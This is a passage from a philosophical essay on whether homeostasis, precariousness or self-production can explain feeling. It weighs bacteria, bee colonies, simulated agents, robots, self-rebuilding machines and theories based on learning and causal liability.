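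If these properties were enough for feeling, the colony might feel something in addition to whatever its bees feel. Putnam ruled out swarms by stipulation. To give a reason for excluding them, a theorist would need to say what a bee has that a colony lacks.

*On the naturalisation of teleology* argues that theories based on how a system's parts maintain one another can't specify who ultimately benefits. When a worker bee dies after stinging a bear, this is bad for the bee but may be good for the colony. Neutrophils likewise die defending the body against bacteria. In both cases something is at stake, but the definitions don't specify whose stake counts. A theory of feeling has to specify this, because a feeling has to belong to someone.

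### Measuring what is at stake

Precariousness seems to come in degrees, and one could measure it by how long a system lasts after it stops maintaining itself. A flame lasts a moment and a thermostat decades. Some bacteria form spores that can survive for many years with almost no metabolism, and a few animals can survive drying out in a similar way. A dried-out animal plausibly feels nothing until it revives, which fits the view that feeling requires an active struggle to stay alive. But by this measure a flame is more precarious than any animal, so greater precariousness can't mean more feeling.

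In 2018, Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert proposed a different kind of measure, based on how much a system's survival depends on its information about its surroundings. They compare what normally happens with what would happen if one scrambled that information. Their own definition of viability uses entropy and asks how far the system stays within a small set of states, but the idea is easier to see with the probability of survival:

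value of the information = survival normally − survival after scrambling

Suppose food is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and an animal survives only if it picks the correct side. Its brain points to the correct side nine times in ten, so it has a 90% chance of survival. Its brain carries about 0.53 bits of information about the food's location, where 1 bit would mean certainty. Now suppose scrambling makes its brain point left and right as often as before, but without any connection to the food. Its chance of survival falls to 50%, so the information adds 40 percentage points to its chance of survival.

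The thermostat scores zero because scrambling its information about the room would make the furnace run at the wrong times but wouldn't harm the thermostat. *E. coli* scores well when food is patchy, because it uses information to find the food. In a broth with food everywhere, its information about where to swim is of no use to it. People who think bacteria feel are unlikely to think that they stop feeling when they have plenty to eat.

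The paralysed volunteers who felt severe air hunger are a clearer counterexample. A machine controlled their breathing, so what their brains registered about carbon dioxide made no difference to whether they survived. Kolchinsky and Wolpert offered their measure as an account of meaningful information, not feeling, and it may work well as one. Simulated agents can also score highly on it, which is a drawback if it is used to measure feeling. For example, Grimbly and colleagues' forager survived much more often when it had better signals about its most urgent need.

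### When a simulated agent runs out of energy

A simulated agent can "die" because the programmer has written a rule that ends the trial when the agent's energy reaches zero. Changing one line would make it immortal. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, help to explain what such an agent lacks by distinguishing systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. These differ in which aspects of a system are part of its definition from the start and which emerge and can fall apart without maintenance.

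Their example is a glider in the Game of Life, a grid of squares that turn on and off by fixed rules. A square that is on stays on if two or three of its eight neighbours are on, and a square that is off turns on if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five squares that moves diagonally across the grid, re-forming itself every four steps. It can disintegrate if it runs into another pattern, even though no rule specifies when gliders die. In this respect the glider is more like an organism than the simulated agent is. However, the grid and its rules never wear out, and the glider does nothing to maintain them.

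A simulated agent isn't precarious, because although its processes would run down without renewal, the agent doesn't do the renewing. One could reply that the agent is a real pattern in a computer's memory, and that this pattern ends when the program deletes it. The charges that store data in ordinary memory chips also leak away, so the computer has to refresh them many times a second. But the computer does this whether or not the agent finds food.

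Seth makes a related point about simulation in general: "Nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer." Some answer that simulated rain might feel wet to someone inside the simulation. Seth replies that this assumes computation is enough for experience, which is the point in dispute. But a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess, so not all simulations are like simulated rain. If feeling is more like chess, the agent's lack of a real metabolism may not matter. Precariousness itself is more like rain, because a simulated need for repair doesn't put any hardware in danger.

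### Robots that can break

A robot with a battery has a real need for energy. Seth allows that physical robots could have energy needs and bodies to protect, and that these could give them real but non-biological homeostasis and allostasis. He denies that this would make them autopoietic. This concession helps Solms, who thinks that the kind of computation matters and not what performs it, because critics who accept it can't dismiss a robot's needs as pretend. Most of the case for denying that the robot feels then depends on autopoiesis.

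In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio proposed building robots that have more at stake. They observed that engineers usually define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, but don't ask whose goals they are. Their robots would have soft bodies with sensors throughout to detect cuts, pressure and strain over their whole surface. The robots would learn to connect these signals with visual and auditory input, and would use the condition of their bodies to decide what to do. Man and Damasio thought that such machines might have something equivalent to feeling, would cope better with changing conditions and would help researchers study feeling.

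Soft robots would adapt to damage and, unlike a thermostat, regulate their own condition. But they would be only slightly more precarious than hard robots. A robot with a flat battery can sit on a shelf until someone charges it, and a torn skin doesn't get much worse overnight. Activity also wears out a robot's joints, whereas a bacterium has to stay active to keep from falling apart.

An engineer could make a robot more precarious by building it from materials that decay quickly. It would be strange if this gave the robot feelings. A defender can fairly reply that fragile parts matter only if the robot keeps replacing them. But then the important property is self-production, not vulnerability.

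### Machines that rebuild themselves

In 2025, Philippe Wyder, Hod Lipson and colleagues described robots made of magnetic bars that can extend and contract. The bars can join, and a robot can pick up more of them to grow or to replace a faulty one. One robot used an extra bar like a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. But the robots don't make the bars, which come from a factory.

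Biologists have an advantage because they can start with living parts. Seth discusses xenobots, clumps of frog cells that organise themselves and move in ways the cells don't in a frog. The cells are autopoietic, although people design some of the clumps. He thinks such artificial systems come closest to human-made autopoiesis but arguably fall short, because biologists modify existing cells rather than build them from scratch. It isn't clear why building from scratch should matter for feeling, since an exact copy of *E. coli* made from simple chemicals would be as precarious as the original.

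Seth concludes that real artificial consciousness would need machines that are "in some relevant sense alive", though not necessarily carbon-based. His main reason is that what living things do can't be separated from what they are. For example, research suggests that some of the electrical pulses in neurons help prevent damaging chemicals from building up, so the same pulse may both carry a signal and protect the cell. This is a good reason to doubt that swapping neurons for chips would be easy, but it doesn't show that feeling depends on the protective function, since an engineer might use separate parts for the two jobs.

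In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, a commentary on Seth's article, Kleiner points out that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to life. Engineers already use predictive processing and build robots, which have bodies, and they are developing chips that operate in continuous time. Even "mortal computation", in which a program can't outlive the hardware it runs on, began as a proposal for industry. Kleiner adds that if self-maintenance is useful to organisms, it may be useful in AI too.

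He thinks this leaves biological naturalists with a dilemma. If they name a specific property such as self-maintenance, they may soon have to count some machines as alive. If they keep switching to properties that machines still lack, they are choosing those properties only to exclude machines. The first option seems acceptable for someone who requires precariousness, because a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself to survive would meet the condition for the same reason a cell does. That option is a problem only for those who want to exclude every possible machine.

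Kleiner's own solution is to define biological naturalism as the claim that no single kind of formal description fits all and only the organisms that can feel pain. If that claim is true, and engineers need a formal description of whatever they build, they couldn't build something that feels just by giving it the right design. But the claim doesn't mention life and would also be true if pain depended on an immaterial soul, so it does little to explain why metabolism or precariousness should matter.

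### Does metabolism itself matter?

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Eric Schwitzgebel doubts that biological naturalists have made their case. Some of them might say that metabolism gives a creature an ability that consciousness requires and ordinary computers lack. They would then have to identify that ability and show that consciousness does require it and that computers can't realistically have it. Schwitzgebel suggests considering a frog, or whichever conscious animal is simplest. Computers can't yet match a frog's behaviour in a complex world, but he sees no principled reason why they never will.

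Others might say that a computer could match the frog in all these respects and still feel nothing, because it lacks the right low-level processes. Schwitzgebel doesn't rule this out, but he thinks it makes consciousness oddly irrelevant to psychology, since two systems could learn, plan, cooperate and describe themselves equally well while only one was conscious. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who holds this view.

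He and Jeremy Pober also argue that intelligent aliens are likely to exist and have probably evolved from many different materials, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if only those that resemble us were conscious. This argument counts against tying feeling to the molecules in our own cells, but less against requiring precariousness, because evolved aliens would presumably also have to feed and repair themselves.

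Schwitzgebel's other challenge is harder to answer. A robot with durable parts and a good battery could in principle learn and avoid damage as well as a frog does, so a defender of precariousness has to explain what the frog gains by having to rebuild itself. Jonas would say that only the frog has needs of its own. That may be a reason to say more matters to the frog, but it isn't evidence that the robot feels nothing.

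| System | Autopoietic? | Adaptive? | Precarious? | If all three are enough | If all three are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room thermostat | no | no | no | undecided | excluded |
| Candle flame | no | no | yes | undecided | excluded |
| *E. coli* and plants | yes | yes | yes | admitted | undecided |
| Immune system as a whole | no | yes | partly | undecided | excluded |
| Honeybee colony | arguably | yes | yes | admitted, if autopoietic | undecided, if autopoietic |
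| Simulated agent with needs | no | only in the simulation | no | undecided | excluded |
| Robot that manages its battery | no | yes, for its charge | barely | undecided | excluded |
| Machine that makes and renews all its parts | yes | yes | yes | admitted | undecided |

(The table treats adaptivity as a separate condition, so a robot can have it without producing itself.)

If feeling requires metabolism in the strict, chemical sense, only the last row changes. That requirement would exclude a self-renewing machine that assembled metal parts, but one that worked by chemistry, like a cell, could still qualify. Nobody has built either kind of machine, so the requirement doesn't affect which existing systems qualify.

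## Does homeostasis still explain anything once the claim is restricted?

The four main restrictions each add a condition to homeostasis: a nervous system that maps the body, prediction, the weighing of several needs, or precariousness. A critic can raise two general objections to this strategy. She can say that adding a condition only to exclude bacteria and thermostats is ad hoc. Or she can accept the condition but argue that it explains feeling by itself, so the theory no longer needs homeostasis.

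### When is a restriction ad hoc?

The rule that water boils at 100 °C fails at an altitude of 3,000 metres, where water boils at about 90 °C. Adding "except on mountains" would protect the rule, but this is ad hoc because the only reason to accept it is that it removes the counterexamples. Adding "at sea-level pressure" removes them too, but it also leads us to expect, correctly, that water in a pressure cooker will boil above 100 °C.

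Suppose a theorist says that homeostasis produces feeling only in systems with kidneys. This condition includes people and excludes bacteria, plants and thermostats, which matches the usual judgments about them. Requiring a skeleton would give the same results. Matching the usual judgments is therefore very little evidence for a condition, especially if the theorist chose it with these cases in mind.

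Better evidence would come from differences within human experience, because people can report what they feel. A good condition might explain why people feel air hunger but not their blood pressure. The kidney theory can't explain this, since a person has kidneys in both cases. A condition also gains support if it correctly predicts something nobody knew when it was proposed.

A condition also gains a little support if theorists proposed it for other reasons, because then they didn't tailor it to the counterexamples. But a condition can be important for something other than feeling. Prediction, for example, may explain a lot about vision but very little about pain.

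None of the four main restrictions is as bad as the one in the kidney example. Solms's does best because it fits fairly well with the fact that we feel air hunger but usually don't feel changes in blood pressure. Damasio's emphasis on certain nerves doesn't explain that difference, and neither does precariousness, but theorists had reasons for proposing both restrictions beyond excluding thermostats.

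### Drawing the line at learning

Ginsburg and Jablonka treat unlimited associative learning as the sign of consciousness. Their theory is a useful comparison because they reached it with a method borrowed from the chemist Tibor Gánti, rather than by restricting a claim about homeostasis. Gánti listed features that most scientists would accept as together sufficient for life, such as metabolism and a boundary. He then looked for one ability that requires all of them, and chose the ability to produce descendants that vary in endlessly many ways.

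Jablonka and Ginsburg (2025), in *Consciousness*, give a similar list of eight features for consciousness. In plainer words than theirs, a conscious animal

- perceives an apple as one thing but can tell its colour, shape and smell apart;
- can value the same thing differently in different conditions;
- attends to some things and ignores others;
- represents the world and its own body;
- holds on to information, so that its experiences last for a time;
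- controls its movements flexibly;
- distinguishes itself from its surroundings and has a stable point of view; and
- lets its perceptions, memories, values and actions influence one another widely.

Unlimited associative learning is supposed to require all eight. An animal capable of it can learn about new combinations of features, build on what it has learned, and learn that the same combination is good in one place and bad in another. It can also learn when there is a gap between a signal and the reward that follows.

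Simpler learning is a poor sign of consciousness, because people can do some of it unconsciously. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness*, a review of Ginsburg and Jablonka's 2019 book, cites experiments in which people learned to fear stimuli they didn't consciously perceive.

This suggests a test using backward masking, in which a second image immediately follows a very brief first one, and people often don't consciously see the first. Jablonka and Ginsburg predict that masking will prevent unlimited associative learning but leave simpler learning intact. They also predict that people with damage to the visual cortex can't learn in this open-ended way about things in the blind part of their visual field. If both predictions are right, the criterion will have the kind of support that the kidney theory lacks. The results would show that this learning requires consciousness, but they would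 leave open whether consciousness can occur without it.

The distinction matters for babies, because a newborn can feel hungry long before it shows any such learning. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that the baby already has the kind of brain that evolved for such learning, and that activity in such a brain is enough for consciousness. This reply is reasonable, but it means that an individual's consciousness depends on how its brain works rather than on what it has learned.

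A less demanding criterion is instrumental learning, in which an animal learns from the results of its own actions. *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning* gives the example of an animal that learns to press a lever for food. In classical conditioning, an animal learns that one event, such as the sound of a buzzer, predicts another. One could propose that evaluation becomes feeling when an animal starts to use it to choose what to do. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* makes a similar suggestion. Many choices are automatic, so affect must accompany only those that an animal learns and uses in later decisions.

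An experiment that Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson published in 1991 gives this idea some support. They taught rats to press a lever for food and then made them ill after eating it. The rats pressed less only if they had tasted the food again before the test, even though the lever delivered no food during the test. It seems a rat must find out that the food is now unpleasant before it stops working for it. That may be because the rat feels disgust, but an engineer could also write a program that updates the value of a food only when it samples that food.

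Other theorists disagree about where to draw the line. Jablonka and Ginsburg report that Walter Veit and Louis Irwin would find their criterion, unlimited associative learning, too demanding, because evaluation based on feelings, together with a sense of self, would be enough. Nicholas Humphrey would find it too lenient, since he thinks an animal could learn this way without feeling anything. Mikhalevich (2025) raises a related problem in *Consciousness at sea*. Unlimited associative learning seems to need a brain that makes information widely available, but information can be available for deciding and acting without being felt.

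### What does homeostasis add to learning?

Homeostasis isn't on Jablonka and Ginsburg's list. Every animal that learns in an open-ended way also regulates itself, so adding "and has homeostasis" to their criterion wouldn't change which animals meet it. The addition would matter only for a machine that could learn this way but had no needs, so homeostasis seems to explain nothing further.

Homeostasis could still help explain feeling even if every animal that learns also regulates itself. Oxygen is present in every room where someone lights a match, and we know it contributes because a match won't light without it. Nobody can do the same experiment with homeostasis, because an animal that stopped regulating itself would soon stop learning too.

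A homeostatic theorist can argue that homeostasis still explains why some things are good or bad before any learning, and that learning spreads this value to other things. On this view, learning has to start from something that is already good or bad. A dog can learn to value a buzzer because food follows it, and then a light because the buzzer follows the light. But it doesn't have to learn to value food, which is good for the dog because it needs energy.

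Jablonka and Ginsburg accept part of this. They write that pain is unpleasant because it signals that the animal is far from homeostasis, and that consciousness creates new goals based on satisfying felt needs.

In 2014, Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin turned a similar idea into a theory of reward. In its simplest form, with one variable, the reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the distance from the set point:

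*r* = |*x*(before) − *x\**| − |*x*(after) − *x\**|

Whether a cold shower is good or bad depends on the person's core temperature. Suppose the set point is 37 °C and the reward is the reduction in distance from it. If the shower cools her from 38 °C to 37.5 °C, the reward is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If it cools her from 36.5 °C to 36.2 °C, the reward is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3.

Human feelings do change in this way. In research he summarised in 1971, the physiologist Michel Cabanac had people sit in a bath and put one hand in water at various temperatures. Cold water felt pleasant to people who were too hot and unpleasant to people who were too cold. The water was the same, so the state of their bodies explains the difference.

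The state of the body can also change the value of something an animal has learned about. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that when a certain lever appeared, a squirt of extremely salty water would follow. The rats kept away from the lever. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats short of salt for the first time in their lives. When the lever next appeared, the rats went up to it and nibbled it, although they had only ever found the salt disgusting and had learned nothing new about it. Their behavior changed because their need for salt had changed.

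These results show that homeostasis explains something, even in animals that learn, but it isn't the only source of good and bad. Rats will work for saccharin, which tastes sweet but provides no energy. Jablonka and Ginsburg think that exploring is pleasant in itself, because animals that explore learn useful things. They also cite the physiologist Derek Denton's observation that a thirsty animal that drinks feels relief many minutes before the water restores its salt balance.

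A defender can reply that sweet things usually contain sugar, that exploration often leads to food, and that a drink will eventually correct the deficit. These points are true, but they explain the pleasures by what was useful to the animal's ancestors or what will happen later, rather than by a deviation the animal is correcting now.

The evidence explains why cold water feels good rather than bad to an overheated person, but not why it feels like anything. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* makes this point about Cabanac's idea that pleasure is a common currency for comparing needs. The idea may explain how animals choose, but it doesn't show that every such choice involves conscious pleasure.

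Mikhalevich uses a distinction from the philosopher Peter Carruthers to show how much depends on what valence is. Valence could be a felt quality, which is always conscious, or the brain's representation of how good or bad something is, which needn't be. If it is a representation, homeostasis could supply all the values that guide an animal's behaviour without producing any feeling. Natural selection might then have favoured valence, with consciousness as a by-product.

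### Could there be feeling without needs?

Some theorists think that good and bad are possible only because of the connection with survival. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sum up one such view, from Bennett and others, as "death grounds meaning". On this view, information processing has no felt character of its own unless the system doing it could really cease to exist.

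They then give the reply of a computational functionalist, who thinks that the right kind of information processing is enough for consciousness. The functionalist says that self-maintenance and homeostasis are features of "*our* consciousness, not of consciousness as such". Animals had to keep themselves alive as they evolved, but it doesn't follow that everything conscious has to.

Defining flight by the way birds' bodies work would imply that bats and bees don't fly, an example Mikhalevich uses for a different purpose. Functionalists think that homeostatic theorists make the same mistake about consciousness. A homeostatic theorist can answer that birds, bats and bees all need lift, and that homeostasis is more like lift than like feathers. We know that flight requires lift but not feathers because we understand how flight works. We don't understand feeling nearly as well, so neither side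 can establish which comparison is right.

The functionalist's reply is stronger against the claim that all consciousness needs homeostasis than against the narrower claim that good and bad feelings do. A machine without needs might see colours and not care about any of them. If the functionalist wants it to feel pleasure and pain as well, she has to say what makes one of its states good. If she says that a state is good when the machine learns to repeat whatever leads to it, then a program that learns to raise its score in a video game would have good states, and the overgeneration objection would apply to her as well.

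Chandaria and colleagues leave the dispute open. They built a statistical model in which the user decides how much weight to give to behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the functions of an organism, and its interaction with its surroundings. The probability that present language models can be conscious ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the weights and how the evidence was read. They warn readers to treat this spread as a sign of how sensitive the model is to its assumptions, not as an established range.

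### Valence in simple systems

Perhaps no condition separates feeling from mere regulation, and feeling becomes fainter as organisms become simpler. Research on very simple systems seems to encourage this view.

*Valuing what happens* (Lyon and Kuchling, 2021) offers a framework for studying valence in any organism, including bacteria. Lyon and Kuchling argue that living things must tell what helps them from what harms them, or they soon die. They point out that Damasio traced the link between homeostasis and affect back to single-celled life some 20 years earlier. Most research on emotion, they add, still ignores animals with very simple nervous systems.

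If they are right, valence didn't suddenly appear with brains. But their subtitle describes an approach to valence "and (potentially) affect", and they are right to be cautious about affect. They define valence by what an organism can discriminate, so finding it in a bacterium shows only that the bacterium responds to value. The 2024 reply to Reber and colleagues, *Cell consciousness*, adds that most bacterial signalling pathways seem to work independently, with no common process for making decisions. If that is right, a bacterium's responses to value may not combine into a single evaluation of how it is doing.

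Michael Levin has looked for surprising abilities in systems much simpler than bacteria. With Taining Zhang and Adam Goldstein, he studied computer programs that sort a row of numbers. Normally one procedure controls the whole row. In their version, each number had its own procedure for changing places with another. The researchers also made some of the numbers unable to move. The rest often still ended up fairly well sorted, and sometimes the row became less orderly before it became more orderly, as if it were going round an obstacle, though nobody had written a rule for this.

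*Diverse Intelligence*, a commentary on Seth's article, takes such "unexpected competencies" as a reason to doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what could be conscious. They are a good reason not to assume that simple systems can do only what their designers intended. But nothing about the sorting programs suggests that being out of order feels bad to them. The programs can also be taken as evidence that getting round obstacles is a weaker sign of a mind than it seemed, since a row of numbers can do it.

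### Causal liability and minimal subjects

In *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind*, a preprint from September 2026, Afshin Khadangi accepts that some very simple systems may have experiences. Khadangi's theory says that a subject exists where a process has to live with the consequences of what it does. "Causal liability" has four conditions:

1. Later states of the process come from earlier ones through an unbroken physical chain.
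2. The process itself settles which of several things happens next.
3. What it settles now affects how it settles things later.
4. The consequences stay with this process, and no copy can take them over.

Khadangi makes two claims about processes that meet these conditions. The modest claim is that they are the right candidates to consider when we ask whether something is conscious. The bolder claim, which Khadangi calls a conjecture, is that all of them and nothing else have at least minimal experience.

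*E. coli* plausibly meets the third condition, because its short-term chemical memory affects when it next tumbles, and Khadangi says that short-lived adaptation can be enough. If a bacterium or an engineered controller meets all four conditions, the bolder claim implies that it has some experience.

One could avoid this result by requiring a certain degree of complexity. Khadangi refuses to do so "unless independent evidence justifies it", because unfamiliar simplicity shouldn't count as evidence against experience in a theory that allows minds made of any material. Khadangi would rather accept an odd result than add an ad hoc condition to remove it.

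The thermostat is harder to exclude than Khadangi suggests. Khadangi says it has no history that a replacement would interrupt, but a thermostat with a dead band stores one bit about its past, and that bit affects what it does next. Khadangi also says that only actually replacing a system matters, not being able to copy it, so a thermostat that nobody replaces shouldn't be excluded on this ground. Khadangi could reply that one bit of memory is too little, but that would set a small complexity threshold, which would need independent evidence like any other.

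The idleness charge applies to this theory too. In 12 trials with language models, Khadangi saved the state of a running program, shut the program down and started a new one from the saved state. The new program did exactly what the old one would have done, but by the theory's standards it was a different process, because it wasn't physically continuous with the old one. Khadangi presents this as evidence that an experiment can separate continuity from computation, and doesn't claim that any of the models is conscious. A functionalist will reply that if continuity makes no difference to anything a system does, it is hard to see what evidence could show that it matters to experience.

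Khadangi admits that there could be a "liability zombie", which meets all four conditions but feels nothing, and says the bolder claim fails if one is possible. The theory may also imply too many subjects. If two parts of an animal would each still meet the conditions after losing contact with each other, they count as two candidates, and on the bolder claim each has its own experience. Khadangi accepts this result too, but says good evidence for a single subject in such an animal would count against the theory.

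Homeostasis isn't one of the four conditions. A controller could meet them by learning from its own decisions, without keeping any variable within a range. If Khadangi is right, homeostasis may be one way for a system to have a stake in its own future, but it isn't what makes the system a subject.

### Can a state be half felt?

In Khadangi's theory, a process either meets the conditions or it doesn't, and only the richness of its experience is a matter of degree. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, calls this type of view weak gradualism. His own view is strong gradualism, which holds that there is probably no sharp line between systems that have no experience and those that have a little.

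Many people find strong gradualism hard to understand, as Chalmers did when he considered a blurry boundary for experience. If being in a state is like anything at all, the state is felt, however faintly, and otherwise it isn't.

A strong gradualist can reply that our failure to imagine a borderline feeling is weak evidence that there are none. To picture one, we imagine having it, so we always picture something we would definitely feel. We would therefore fail whether or not borderline feelings exist.

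She can also compare feeling to life, which once seemed to be all or nothing. A virus evolves but has no metabolism of its own, so it has only some of the features on a list like Gánti's. Biologists can describe a virus completely without deciding whether to call it alive. If feeling also depends on several features, an animal might have some but not all of them, and there might be no definite answer to whether it feels.

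The comparison is helpful but not decisive. Once we know how a virus works, whether it is alive seems to be mostly a question of how to use a word. But even if we knew everything about a worm's nervous system, we would still seem to face a real question about whether touching a hot surface hurts it. The strong gradualist has to say that this appearance is mistaken, which is hard to accept about pain.

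Godfrey-Smith holds his view mainly because consciousness probably evolved gradually. He admits that gradual evolution suggests, but does not imply, that consciousness comes in degrees. Water that cools steadily still freezes at a definite temperature, and brains that changed slightly with each generation could also have become conscious at a definite point.

Even if feeling comes in degrees, a homeostatic theorist has to say what makes one creature feel more than another. Better regulation can't be enough, since the human body controls blood acidity very precisely without our feeling it. Godfrey-Smith's account relies on nervous systems, and especially on large-scale patterns of electrical activity in them. He finds such patterns in flies and even in *Hydra*, a freshwater relative of jellyfish with at most a few thousand neurons, and he says that plants and bacteria are "out". If the degree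 of feeling depends on this kind of activity, or on learning, or on the number of needs a creature has to weigh, then that added condition, rather than homeostasis, determines how much the creature feels. Homeostasis would still help to determine whether what it feels is good or bad.
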